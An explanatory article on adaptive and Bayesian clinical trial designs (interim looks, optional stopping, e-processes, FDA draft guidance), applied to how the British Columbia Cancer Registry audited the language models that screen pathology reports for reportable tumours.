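A poor model does less harm if it guides only how the trial is run. Marc Walton, who dealt with the ASTIN team for the FDA, told the panel that regulators would rely on the 90-day results of all patients and that the early scores mattered only for choosing doses. A misleading model could therefore have assigned patients to uninformative doses, but it could not have made a useless drug look effective in the final analysis.

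Quick outcomes also make a trial less sensitive to fast enrolment. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints* (2026) simulated a 300-patient cancer trial that steered patients towards the best treatment. The allocation rule compared patients first on how long they lived without their cancer progressing, and used tumour response and side effects when that comparison was not yet possible. Faster enrolment reduced the share of patients on the best treatment only from 43.3% to 40.6%, and power hardly changed.

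AWARD-5, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide that enrolled patients from 2008 to 2011, used early results to choose doses for its second stage. In the first stage, the investigators compared seven doses with a placebo and an existing drug, sitagliptin. They analysed the data every two weeks without pausing enrolment, and shifted new patients towards the doses that were doing better. They scored each dose on blood sugar, weight, heart rate and blood pressure, and used a model for each measure to predict later results from earlier ones. Once the predictive probabilities were favourable enough, the trial would move into the second stage with one or two doses and fixed randomisation.

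Berry reports that the switch came at the earliest time the protocol allowed, before any patient had reached the 12-month visit that defined the outcome. The chosen doses were 0.75 mg and 1.5 mg. Berry estimates that moving directly to the second stage saved at least a year compared with running two separate trials. The FDA approved both doses in 2014, which suggests that the early predictions were good enough for choosing doses. But they did not settle which dose was best for every patient. The FDA approved two higher doses in 2020 after another trial, and one of them, 3 mg, had been among the original seven.

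### Partial credit for incomplete follow-up

Sometimes the only early information about a patient is that nothing has happened yet. This is common in trials that look for the highest safe dose of a cancer treatment. If a patient will be monitored for a year and has had no severe side effects after six months, that is some evidence that the dose is safe, but less than a full year without them would provide.

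Cheung and Chappell (2000), in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities*, proposed a way to use such evidence, the time-to-event continual reassessment method. The original continual reassessment method estimates how the risk of severe side effects rises with the dose, and gives the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target. It uses only patients with complete follow-up. The time-to-event version includes the others with a weight, w, that grows from 0 to 1 as follow-up proceeds. If p is the probability of severe side effects over the whole period, a patient who has had none so far contributes

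1 − w × p

to the likelihood, instead of 1 − p. A patient who has had severe side effects counts in full immediately.

*Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* gives the weights for a trial that combined radiotherapy with a new drug for head and neck cancer. A patient without severe side effects had a weight of 60% after 8 weeks, 80% after 12 weeks and 100% after 52 weeks. If p, the risk of severe side effects, is 30%, the patient's contribution to the likelihood is 0.82 after 8 weeks, 0.76 after 12 weeks and 0.70 after 52 weeks. A lower contribution is stronger evidence against a risk as high as 30%, so longer follow-up without severe side effects counts for more.

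The method works well only if the weights match the timing of the side effects. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* found that 33 of 61 published trials using it assumed that side effects were equally likely at any time in the observation period. If most side effects occur near the end, this assumption gives a patient who is halfway through without one half the weight of a fully observed patient, even though most of the risk is still to come. *Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method* warns that when side effects occur late and enrolment is fast, investigators using the method raise doses too aggressively. One remedy, in *Monitoring late-onset toxicities in phase I trials*, is to suspend enrolment temporarily when the predicted risk to new patients is high.

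The same idea can help investigators judge whether a treatment works. Lin, Coleman and Yuan (2018), in *TOP*, describe a trial of up to 40 patients that should stop if the response rate is probably 20% or less. After 20 patients have enrolled, 11 have completed their 120 days of follow-up, 3 of whom responded, and the other 9 are still being followed. The response rate is 15% if all 20 are counted, which treats the 9 as failures, and 27% if only the 11 are counted, which ignores the time the 9 have already spent without responding.

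Lin and colleagues instead count each waiting patient as the fraction of follow-up they have completed. The fractions for the nine waiting patients add up to 3, so the 20 patients count as 14, and the response rate is 21%. With 3 responses, the rule would stop the trial only if the count had reached 15.4, so enrolment continues. To guard against fast enrolment, the investigators would suspend it at this look until more results came in if more than half of the patients were waiting and there were not already enough responses to continue.

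### Closing enrolment while follow-up continues

Investigators can also stop enrolling and wait for the remaining results before analysing the data, as they did in the breast cancer trial CALGB 49907. This works best when they expect a clear answer from the patients already enrolled. If they stop because the treatment is useless, the patients whose results are pending have already been exposed to it, and their results will probably only confirm the decision.

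I-SPY 2, a platform trial in breast cancer that Berry designed, closed individual treatment arms in this way. The investigators kept each closure confidential until every patient in the arm had undergone surgery, when doctors could see whether the cancer had gone. Announcing it sooner could have affected how doctors treated patients still waiting for surgery.

### When patients and care change during the trial

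A trial that enrols for years also faces changes in its patients and their care. Krams and colleagues noted that stroke care was improving as more hospitals opened specialist units. Such changes affect every arm, so randomisation protects against them as long as investigators compare patients who enrolled in the same period.

Adaptive randomisation can weaken this protection. Suppose two treatments are equally good, each with a 50% recovery rate, and the first 100 patients are split evenly between them. One treatment looks slightly better by chance, so the investigators assign 80 of the next 100 patients to it. Meanwhile, care improves and the recovery rate rises to 70% on both treatments. Over the whole trial, the expected results are 81 recoveries in 130 patients (62%) on the favoured treatment and 39 in 70 (56%) on the other. This expected difference comes entirely from timing, and it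 disappears if the investigators compare the treatments within each period.

ASTIN always assigned at least 20% of its patients to placebo, partly because Walton feared that the patient population might shift as hospitals joined and left the trial. The minimum might make the trial slightly less efficient, but it ensured that there would be placebo patients for comparison throughout.

The problem is worse in platform trials, because treatments join at different times. REMAP-CAP began as a permanent platform for testing pneumonia treatments. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) reports that it turned to COVID-19 within two days of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic, and eventually randomised more than 24,000 patients across 66 interventions in 15 countries. Treatment changed quickly during those years, with steroids, for example, becoming standard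 for severely ill patients in mid-2020. A patient who received usual care in the spring of 2020 was therefore a poor match for one who received a new drug a year later.

Trialists call control patients concurrent if they enrolled while the new treatment was available in the trial, and non-concurrent if they enrolled earlier. Suppose 35% of 200 early control patients die, but only 25% of 100 later ones do, because care has improved. The trial adds an ineffective drug in the later period, and 25 of the 100 patients who receive it die. This matches the death rate among the concurrent controls but is lower than the 32% rate among all 300 controls, so comparing the drug with all of them would make it seem to save lives.

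Trialists disagree about whether to discard the earlier controls or adjust them. I-SPY 2 adjusted them with what Berry calls a "time machine". The investigators used data from all the arms to estimate how results had changed over time, then corrected the earlier controls and gave them less weight. This typically gave them about ten times as many controls as patients on a new treatment, while they had to assign only about a fifth of new patients to the control arm.

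In the example, the investigators could estimate the correction from another drug that was in the trial throughout. If deaths on that drug also fell by 10 percentage points, they could subtract 10 points from the early controls' death rate and get the right answer. But this assumes that better care helped every arm equally. If better care made that drug redundant, deaths on it might not have fallen at all. The investigators would then subtract too little, and the new drug would still look better than it was.

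The gain from the extra controls is also limited. With 100 patients on the new drug and 100 concurrent controls, the difference in death rates is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Using all 300 controls reduces this to about 10 points at best, assuming the adjustment adds no uncertainty. Even an unlimited number of controls would reduce it only to 8.5, while the bias from a wrong adjustment has no such limit. Earlier controls are therefore most attractive when patients are scarce and care is stable, as in some rare diseases, and least attractive in a pandemic. Mukherjee and Wason used only concurrent controls in their simulations.

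A hospital that replaces its language model faces the same choice. If it compares the new version's accuracy this month with the old version's accuracy last year, the old version is a non-concurrent control, and a change in the reports could be mistaken for a change in the software. Running both versions on this month's reports would avoid this problem, and it would take expert reviewers little extra time because they need to read each report only once.

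## Do repeated looks at the data make the conclusions unreliable?

Repeated looks at the data make investigators more likely to declare a useless treatment a success. But they do not change what a posterior probability means, as long as the prior and the statistical model are right. Statisticians have argued for decades about which of these facts should govern trial design.

Repeated looks add errors because each one is another opportunity to declare success by chance. In the 40-patient trial, suppose the drug's true response rate is exactly 30%, which is not good enough. If the investigators analyse the results only once, after 40 patients, they need 17 responses to declare success, and they will get that many by chance 6.3% of the time. If they also look after 20 patients, and stop for success with 10 or more responses, they will wrongly declare success 8.8% of the time. The error rate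 rises even though they use the same 95% threshold at both analyses and calculate every posterior correctly.

### Why many Bayesians see no problem

In 1963, the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that researchers may properly keep collecting data until they settle the point or run out of time, money or patience. Statisticians call this practice optional stopping.

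A simplified example shows the reasoning. Suppose that half of all new drugs are useless, with a 30% response rate, and half are effective, with a 50% response rate. Investigators test one of them, look after every patient, and stop as soon as there is at least a 95% probability that the drug is effective. Each response is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, times as likely with an effective drug as with a useless one. Each failure to respond is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, times as likely. If 8 of the first 11 patients respond, the likelihood ratio is

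1.67^8 × 0.71^3 ≈ 21.7 (before rounding the factors),

and because the two kinds of drug were equally common to begin with, the probability that this one is effective is 21.7/22.7, or 95.6%.

Among thousands of such trials, those that produced exactly this sequence of results would include about 21.7 effective drugs for every useless one. This ratio is the same whether the investigators had planned to stop at 11 patients or stopped because they had just crossed the threshold. Their plan determines which sequences end a trial, but not how often each kind of drug produces a given sequence. Every trial that stops for success has reached at least a 95% probability that the drug works, so at least 95% of the successes will be effective drugs, however often the investigators look.

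Early stopping distorts the raw results. In this trial 73% of patients responded, although no drug in the example has a true response rate above 50%. A prior that gives little weight to very large effects corrects for this by lowering the estimate.

### What happens when the prior is wrong

The argument depends on the claim that half of all drugs are effective. If the true share is one in ten, the same 11 patients give odds of 21.7 to 9, so the drug has a 71% chance of being effective, but the investigators would still report 95.6%.

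Frequent looks make a wrong prior more harmful, because investigators who stop as soon as they cross the threshold always stop with barely enough evidence. If they had instead treated 100 patients and seen 50 responses, the likelihood ratio would have been about 6,100, and the drug would almost certainly be effective whether one in two drugs worked or one in ten. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods likewise warns that a design is more sensitive to its prior when the trial is small or has an early interim analysis.

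Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald object in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2021) that the priors in many published analyses do not express anyone's beliefs. Researchers often use a default prior, chosen for its mathematical properties. It is then little reassurance that the posterior would be right on average if treatment effects followed that prior, since nobody thinks they do.

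Some default priors depend on the stopping rule. One popular choice, the Jeffreys prior, is Beta(½, ½) for a response rate if investigators fix the number of patients in advance. If they plan to enrol patients until they see a set number of responses, it becomes Beta(0, ½). With 9 responses in 20 patients, the posterior mean is 45.2% under the first plan and 43.9% under the second. The difference is small, but according to Edwards and colleagues' argument there should be none. De Heide and Grünwald's objection does not apply to investigators who really believe their prior, or to those who use certain default priors in problems with the right symmetry.

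### Limiting errors when there is no effect

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly. They want a limit on the Type I error rate that holds without any assumption about how many treatments work. Regulators have a practical reason to agree, since the company that proposes the prior also hopes to sell the drug. The usual limit in trials meant to support drug approval is 2.5%, counting only errors in the treatment's favour.

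According to the FDA, Bayesians measure false positives as a share of all positive conclusions, while frequentists measure them as a share of trials in which the treatment has no effect. Suppose investigators test 1,000 drugs, with a 2.5% Type I error rate and 80% power. If half the drugs work, there will be about 12 false successes and 400 true ones, so 3% of successes are false. If only 100 work, there will be about 22 false successes and 80 true ones, so 22% are false, even though the Type I error rate is still 2.5%.

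To measure the effect of repeated looks, Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial with up to 200 patients in each of two arms. The response rate was 30% in the control arm and either 30% or 45% in the treatment arm. They analyzed the data after every 10 patients per arm, 20 times in all. They ran 50,000 trials for each treatment response rate and started the Bayesian analyses from the Jeffreys prior in both arms.

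A rule that declared success whenever the treatment had more than a 97.5% probability of being better had a Type I error rate of 13.5%. An ordinary significance test, repeated at every look without correction, had a rate of 14.8%. With unlimited looks and no maximum size, either rule would eventually declare every treatment with no effect a success. This doesn't contradict the Bayesian argument, which is that the conclusions are accurate on average over all the effects the prior allows. The Type I error rate is calculated for an effect of exactly zero, where the rule performs worst, and a smooth prior gives that single value no weight.

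Investigators can keep the posterior rule and limit its errors by calibrating it. They simulate many trials of a useless treatment and raise the threshold until an acceptably small share of them succeed. In this design, the threshold had to rise from 97.5% to about 99.8%. The calibration holds only for the simulated design, so investigators have to simulate again if the prior, the control arm's response rate or the number of looks changes.

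Group sequential designs are the standard frequentist solution. The investigators divide the permitted error among the planned looks. At each one they calculate z, the observed difference between the arms divided by its standard error, and stop if it exceeds a boundary. For a single analysis with a 2.5% error rate, the boundary is 1.96. Sokolova and Sokolov used a boundary modelled on the work of Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming,

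z ≥ c/√t,

where t is the fraction of the planned patients with results, and c is a constant set by simulation. With c at 2.145, the boundary was 9.59 at the first look, 3.03 halfway through, and 2.145 at the end. Early success was therefore almost impossible, but the investigators paid only a small price at the final analysis.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-process limits the Type I error rate without requiring a schedule of looks. It is easiest to understand as the wealth of someone who bets that the treatment works, at odds that would be fair if it did not work.

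Suppose patients arrive in pairs, one in each arm, and the bettor starts with $1. Before each pair's results, the bettor stakes a fraction λ of their current wealth on the treatment. If only the treated patient responds, they win the stake. If only the control patient responds, they lose it. If both respond or neither does, nothing changes hands. After n pairs their wealth is

E = (1 + λD₁) × (1 + λD₂) × … × (1 + λDₙ),

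where D is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If the treatment has no effect, wins and losses are equally likely, whatever the response rate, so the bettor can't expect to make money.

The investigators declare success if the bettor's wealth ever reaches $40. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance of this to 1 in 40, or 2.5%, if the treatment has no effect. To see why, suppose the bettor quits on reaching $40, and let q be the probability of getting there. Their average final wealth is then at least $40 × q. But no quitting strategy can turn fair bets into a profit, so the average cannot exceed the original $1, and q is at most 1/40. This limit doesn't depend on how often anyone looks at the data or how large the trial is.

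For a numerical run, Sokolova and Sokolov went back to a trial from 1965 that compared four operations for duodenal ulcer, with 100 patients each. Seven patients died after operation A and one after operation C. The bets were that A was the deadlier operation, with λ at 0.727, so a death after A alone multiplied the bettor's wealth by 1.727, and a death after C alone multiplied it by 0.273. The original order of the deaths was not available, so Sokolova and Sokolov simulated one. The bettor's wealth peaked at $45.80, which is what seven wins in a row produce:

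1 → 1.73 → 2.98 → 5.15 → 8.90 → 15.4 → 26.5 → 45.8

The death after C would then have reduced it to $12.50, but by that time it had already passed $40.

Operation B also had one death, yet in that comparison the wealth peaked at only about $15, roughly what five wins produce if the loss comes next. So the same totals, seven deaths against one, led to a success in one comparison and not in the other. Ville's inequality allows for this kind of luck when it limits the error rate, but two committees with the same totals could still reach different decisions. A posterior based on the totals would be the same in both comparisons. The original Bayesian analysis put the probability that A was deadlier at 98% each time. (Sokolova and Sokolov chose the size of the bets partly from the death rates the trial had observed, so the run illustrates the method but is not a valid test.)

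E-processes are closely related to Bayesian statistics. In the example with two kinds of drug, the likelihood ratio of 21.7 is also the wealth, in dollars, of someone who started with $1 and bet against the drug being useless. By Ville's inequality, at most 1 useless drug in 19 would ever reach a ratio of 19, which is the ratio needed for a 95% probability when half of all drugs work. The error rate stays limited in this example because the investigators considered only two possible response rates and gave half the weight to the rate for a useless drug.

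The bettor must decide how much to stake before seeing each result. If w is the probability that only the treated patient responds and l is the probability that only the control patient does, wealth grows fastest in the long run when

λ = (w − l) / (w + l).

With response rates of 45% and 30%, w is 0.315 and l is 0.165, so λ is about 0.31. At that stake, the bettor would need about 155 pairs to reach $40. A bettor who staked 10% would reach $40 within 200 pairs in only 12% of trials of this effective treatment, and one who staked 50% would do so in 59%. The Type I error rate was at most 1.4% at every stake simulated. A badly chosen stake can therefore make investigators miss an effective treatment, but unlike a badly chosen prior, it can't make them accept useless treatments too often.

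Investigators can also bet that a treatment falls short of some minimum benefit. In another simulation, the treatment improved the response rate by 3 percentage points, but doctors wanted at least 10. With up to 300 patients per arm and a 10% limit on the chance of wrongly giving up on a good enough treatment, the method detected futility in 53.5% of trials. The same method could test whether an AI system has fallen below its performance floor.

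### What each guarantee costs

The table compares the rules in the simulated trial with 20 looks. The last two columns apply the simulated error rates and power to two hypothetical collections of treatments, in which each treatment either has no effect or raises the response rate from 30% to 45%.

| Rule | Type I error | Power | Average patients per arm if the treatment works | False successes if half of treatments work | False successes if one in ten works |
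|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior above 97.5% | 13.5% | 93.2% | 76 | 13% | 57% |
| Posterior above about 99.8% | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 | 3% | 21% |
| Group sequential | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 | 3% | 21% |
| E-process | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 | 2% | 13% |

A wrong prior can make false successes look rarer than they are. Investigators who used the uncalibrated posterior rule would report that each success had less than a 2.5% chance of being false. If half of treatments did nothing, 13% of successes would be false. A committed Bayesian could fairly reply that the mistake was to use a prior that gave no weight to treatments that do nothing.

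The group sequential rule has the highest power of the three rules that kept to the limit, but the comparison is not quite even because it used the whole 2.5% allowance, while the calibrated Bayesian rule used 2.0% and the e-process used about half the allowance. The Bayesian rule also lost power because its threshold was the same at every look. A posterior probability of 99.8% corresponds to a z of about 2.9, so the final analysis required much stronger evidence than the 2.145 of the group sequential design. This loss of power is not inherent to Bayesian monitoring, because designers can make early thresholds stricter than late ones, as Ryan and colleagues did in their OSCAR designs.

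The e-process loses the most power when effects are small. Across 18 versions of the trial, with 5 or 20 looks, its power was 2 to 29 percentage points lower than the group sequential rule's. Sokolova and Sokolov also simulated a trial with 2,000 patients per arm, using the death rates from a large British trial of dexamethasone for COVID-19 (22.9% with the drug and 25.7% without). The e-process had 31% power, while a conventional trial of that size with a single analysis would have had about 54%.

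### Looking after every patient

The ranking appears to reverse when investigators look at the data after every pair of patients. Sokolova and Sokolov report that the power of the e-process rose to 75%, while that of the group sequential rule fell to 10%. They conclude that continuous monitoring requires a group sequential boundary so strict that it is effectively unreachable.

The collapse seems instead to be an artefact of calculating z from four patients. The group sequential rule had a Type I error rate of 4.3% in this simulation, so the calibration had missed its 2.5% target. After two pairs, both treated patients may have responded and neither control patient. There is then no variation within either arm, so the estimated standard error is zero, z is infinite, and the trial crosses any boundary. The chance of this is 4.4% (0.3² × 0.7²) if the treatment is useless and 9.9% (0.45² × 0.7²)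 if it works, which almost exactly match the reported error rate and power. The reported average size of 180 patients per arm also fits, because that is the average if a tenth of trials stop after two pairs and the rest run to 200.

A standard result about random walks gives a better idea of how much continuous monitoring lowers power. If investigators watch z continuously and the treatment is useless, the chance that z ever crosses an O'Brien–Fleming boundary is about twice the chance that it is above the boundary at the end. To keep the chance of ever crossing at 2.5%, c has to be 2.24, compared with 2.145 for 20 looks. With that boundary, the trial would have about 86% power, well above the e-process's 75%. The approximation behind this calculation is poor for very small samples, so the investigators would have to wait for a few dozen patients before their first look.

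This boundary also works if investigators look irregularly, because skipping looks can only reduce the number of false successes. Investigators who know the maximum size of their trial can therefore decide during the trial when to look, without using an e-process. An e-process is more useful when samples are very small, because its error limit is exact. It is also more useful when the study has no maximum size, as when a hospital monitors an AI system for as long as the system runs.

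### What regulators accept

The FDA published its guidance as a draft in January 2026 and invited comments for 60 days. It covers trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. The criterion for success usually takes the form

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the decision threshold. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c.

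A company can calibrate the criterion to a Type I error rate, usually 2.5%. The FDA suggests this for complex adaptive designs in which the prior includes no outside information. The company may be able to use a sceptical prior instead of raising the threshold. In the example with two kinds of drug, investigators who initially assumed that 32% of drugs are effective would need a likelihood ratio of 40 to reach 95%. By Ville's inequality, at most 2.5% of useless drugs would ever reach that ratio.

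Alternatively, the company and the FDA can agree on a prior that accurately summarises what is known, and treat the posterior as the actual probability that the drug works. If that probability is 98%, there is a 2% chance that the drug does not work, and they decide whether that is low enough. Edwards and colleagues take this position, but the FDA accepts it only if the prior is credible. The FDA also asks companies to calculate how the design would perform if the true effects followed a different distribution from the prior.

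International rules on adaptive trials are also unsettled. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, has drafted a guideline on these trials called E20. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that companies objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones. The council had not finalised E20 by its assembly in June 2026. According to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, the guideline it adopted in final form there was an annex on good clinical practice, and the next assembly was due in November.

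The remaining option in the FDA's draft is to choose the threshold by weighing the consequences of each mistake. If approving an ineffective drug would do 19 times as much harm as rejecting an effective one, the regulator minimizes expected harm by approving a drug only if its probability of working is above 95%. If the disease is deadly and has no other treatment, rejecting an effective drug does more harm, so the threshold should be lower. A hospital could set the threshold for withdrawing an AI system in the same way, by comparing the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed failure.

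## How did a cancer registry audit its language models on the pattern of a trial?

The British Columbia Cancer Registry designed its audit as an equivalence trial, a conventional type of trial that tests whether two treatments work about equally well. In place of treatments, the audit compared two ways of classifying a pathology report, by language model and by expert. It resembled a Bayesian trial only in how the registry spread the work over a year.

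### The sorting task

A reportable tumour is one the registry must record. Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* that a high-grade carcinoma in the pelvis is reportable, but a basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) on the eyebrow is not. Laboratories send the registry about 855,000 pathology reports a year. The registry excludes about 285,000 of them, such as those for patients from outside the province, and runs the rest through eMaRC, a program from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that searches for listed terms.

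eMaRC flags about 127,000 reports a year as reportable, and about 38,000 of these are false positives. The program can miss fewer than 1% of reportable tumours, but only by flagging many reports that it should not. Registrars, the experts who code cancer cases, used to read every flagged report. At a minute each, that takes about 2,100 hours a year. According to BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research*, the registry had a two-year backlog.

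The language model was meant to reread the flagged reports and remove the false positives. A registrar loses a minute if it lets a non-reportable tumour through, but a cancer may go unrecorded if it removes a reportable one, although registrars may still find it in another report on the same patient. *Learning from Lost Provenance* (Ruocco, Simkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry dataset in which patients had an average of 4.3 reports each.

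### Experts and model as the two arms

The registry drew a random sample of the reports that eMaRC had flagged, so the sample left out any tumours that eMaRC had missed. The model and the expert reviewers each classified every report in the sample. The reviewers had one minute per report, and their screens did not show whether the model or eMaRC had already classified it.

Gondara and colleagues liken this to a single-blind randomised trial because both sides read identical reports, so neither could get more of the long or confusing ones. A closer parallel is a trial in which every patient receives both treatments. Such trials are hard to run because the first treatment may change a patient's response to the second, but reports don't have this problem because reading them doesn't change them.

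As in other equivalence trials, the registry's null hypothesis was that the accuracy of the model and the experts differed by at least the equivalence margin, δ, which it set at 2 percentage points. Most trials instead start from the null hypothesis that the treatments do not differ. The model would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay between −2 and +2 points. With too few reports, the interval would be wide and the model would fail for lack of evidence.

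After this reversal, a Type I error means passing a model that is not good enough, and a Type II error means failing a sound one. The customary 5% limit on Type I errors therefore guards against the more serious mistake.

### Why 1,506 reports

The registry calculated its sample size with the formula

N = 2 × ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / δ)² × p × (1 − p).

Here α and β are the permitted rates of Type I and Type II errors, and p is the accuracy expected of the experts. Each z is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with the probability in its subscript. The registry put p at 98%, based on earlier estimates, and chose an α of 5% and a β of 2.5%, which means 97.5% power. Both z values are then 1.96, so

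N = 2 × (3.92 / 0.02)² × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 1,506.

A margin of 1 point instead of 2 would have required 6,024 reports. At the 2-point margin, 770 would have been enough for 80% power, which is common in drug trials. So about half of the reports the reviewers read served to reduce the risk of failing a sound model.

The sample size depends on the margin and the error rates, and choosing an equivalence design does not reduce it. Gondara and colleagues chose an equivalence trial partly because they expected it to need a smaller sample than a trial designed to show that one side is better, but the same formula gives a sample of 1,506 for a trial designed to detect a 2-point difference.

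The formula is also meant for two independent groups. *Efficacy of the combination of modern medicine and traditional Chinese medicine*, the protocol for a trial in patients with lung scarring after COVID-19, uses a nearly identical formula and defines N as the size of the group. A drug trial with the registry's values would therefore need 1,506 patients in each arm, or 3,012 altogether. The registry needed only 1,506 reports because the model and the experts both read each one.

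Testing both sides on the same reports can further reduce the number needed. Reports that both sides classify correctly, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference in accuracy. If each side errs on 2% of reports and the errors are independent, exactly one side is right on 3.9% of reports, and the formula gives the correct sample size. If half of each side's errors fall on the same difficult reports, exactly one side is right on only 2%, and about half as many reports are needed.

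### The first model fails

The first model had done well on its test set, but the audit found much lower accuracy for both kinds of tumour.

| Accuracy | Reportable tumours | Non-reportable tumours |
|---|---|---|
| First model, test set | 98% | 90% |
| First model, audit | 85% | 70% |
| Second model, test set | 98% | 92% |

About 89,000 of the reports that eMaRC flags each year describe reportable tumours. A model with 98% accuracy would wrongly remove about 1,800 of them, and one with 85% accuracy would remove more than 13,000.

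The registry found two causes. One was the training data, 40,000 flagged reports from 2021. To cover every kind of non-reportable tumour, the team had included far more of the rare kinds than the registry normally receives. The test set was drawn at random from the same collection, so it had the same unrealistic mix and could not reveal the problem.

The other cause was the model's design. One component extracted features from the report, such as the site and type of the tumour, and a second used them to decide whether the tumour was reportable. The team had set the probability cut-offs for that decision using another part of the same collection, and these cut-offs did not suit the reports that arrived in practice. Neither cause involved drift, so the model was probably inaccurate from its first day in use.

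Gondara and colleagues also say that the model's complexity made it hard to see what was going wrong. BC Cancer had described what appears to be the same model, piloted from September to November 2022, as unusually easy to understand because it followed the questions a registrar would ask. It reported that the registry's experts therefore trusted the model, which helped the registry deploy it quickly. If it was the same model, the experts trusted it because they understood its logic, which did not show them whether its answers were right.

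### A second model and a second audit

The registry then trained a simpler system on a random sample of 40,000 flagged reports from 2021, of which 65% were truly reportable. It combined two language models and removed a report only if both classified it as non-reportable. On test reports from 2021, the two models separately recognised 97% and 96% of reportable tumours, and together they recognised 98%. If their errors had been independent, the combination would have missed only about 0.1% rather than about 2%, so the models must often have failed on the same reports.

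The second test was also broader than the first. It covered 30,400 reports from three years, though only 400 were from 2023 because the registry had not yet processed that year's reports. The system has been in use since January 2024, and the registry says it has saved 900 hours of manual work.

In the second audit, the system was about as accurate as it had been in testing. Gondara and colleagues report that the confidence interval for the difference between the system and the experts lay within the 2-point margin, so the system passed. They do not give the interval or the number of errors. The result is also hard to interpret because the experts were both the comparator and the reference standard.

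In a drug trial, the investigators judge both arms by an outcome such as survival, which neither treatment defines. In this audit, the experts' answers were correct by definition, so the experts would always score 100%. Compared with 100%, a system with 98% accuracy on reportable tumours and 92% on non-reportable ones would be 2 and 8 points worse, and would fail. The reported result makes sense if the registry compared the system's accuracy on reportable tumours with the 98% it had assumed for the experts. On that basis, the system did as well as the experts on reportable tumours, which matter most, but the audit did not show that it matched them on non-reportable ones.

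The experts' own mistakes also lower the system's score. If the system and the experts each misclassify 2% of reports, independently of each other, they will disagree on 3.9% of reports, and the system will appear to be 96% accurate when it is actually 98% accurate. The first model's failure was too large for this to explain, but an error of this size is serious when the margin is only 2 points.

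A second expert could help by reading some of the same reports without seeing the first expert's answers. If the two experts disagreed on 4% of reports, the registry could hardly fault a system for disagreeing with one of them equally often. In *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (Gondara, Arbour and colleagues, 2025), the registry's team recommends having several people label the same records and measuring how often they agree, though as a way to improve training data.

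### Twelve monthly batches

At a minute per report, 1,506 reports take about 25 hours to read, a small fraction of the 900 hours the new system saved. But the reviewers had other duties, and the registry could not release enough of them at once. It therefore split the sample into twelve equal monthly batches of about 126 reports, each taking about two hours to read. The registry could check each batch for early signs of trouble, and would analyse all twelve together at the end of the year.

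Gondara and colleagues write that the registry's scheme "mirrors the principles of Bayesian clinical trial designs", because both use continuous accrual and repeated analyses. They do not take the comparison further. The table shows how much of a Bayesian adaptive trial the scheme includes.

| Part of a Bayesian adaptive trial | Registry's monthly audit |
|---|---|
| Steady accrual | About 126 reports a month |
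| Frequent looks at the data | Every month |
| Prior | None |
| Posterior or predictive probability | None |
| Decision thresholds for interim looks | None stated |
| Rule for what to do when a threshold is crossed | None stated |

The features the registry adopted are common to adaptive trials in general, whether or not they use Bayesian statistics. The audit's sample size and final analysis are conventional.

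The lack of thresholds matters more in practice, because someone has to decide whether a month's poor results are due to chance. A batch of 126 would include about 88 reportable tumours. At 98% accuracy, the system would misclassify about two of them, and one month's accuracy estimate would be uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. A single batch therefore can't show that the system is within 2 points of the experts, but it can reveal a large failure.

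Suppose the registry had decided to investigate after any month with six or more errors on reportable tumours. A model with 85% accuracy, like the first one, would have triggered an investigation in its first month 99% of the time. A model with 95% accuracy would have done so only 28% of the time. A sound model with 98% accuracy would have caused a false alarm in about 1% of months, or about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm over a year.

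The year-end analysis also depends on the registry keeping the same model all year. If the registry finds a problem in the fourth month and replaces the model, the twelve batches will cover two models, and neither will have the 1,506 reports that the calculation requires. Adaptive trials avoid this difficulty by specifying in advance how investigators will analyse the data after a change.

### Auditing after 2024

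*Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* recommends a small audit before deployment and regular audits afterwards, "such as every six months", and refers readers to the 2024 method for choosing the sample and its size. A six-month interval may suit an organisation with few experts, but the first model could have wrongly removed more than 6,000 reports in that time.

The paper also says the registry aimed to reduce false positives while keeping false negatives below 2%. That is a more direct target than equivalence. An auditor can test it by taking reports that experts found reportable and counting how many the model rejected. This requires no assumption about how accurate the experts are relative to the model, though errors in the experts' readings would still affect the count.

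The registry has since given language models a harder task, assigning each reportable tumour to a group such as breast, lung or skin. Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *ELM*, describe a system with nineteen groups. They tested it on 2,058 randomly selected reports from 2023 and 2024, which experts had labelled one by one, and both its average precision and its average recall were 94%. (Precision is the share of reports assigned to a group that belong there, and recall is the share of a group's reports that the system finds.)

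A model can perform well on average and still fail badly on a rare group. Ruocco and colleagues tested a newer model on 2,057 expert-labelled reports from 2025. It did better than the alternatives overall and found 89% of the sarcomas, which are cancers of tissues such as muscle and fat. But only 25% of the reports it labelled as sarcoma were sarcomas, because it also gave that label to many other tumours, especially skin cancers. Sarcomas made up under 3% of the reports in the registry data used to develop the model. At that rate, a random audit of 1,506 reports would include about 40 sarcomas, or three or four a month, which is too few to measure precisely what share of sarcomas the model finds.

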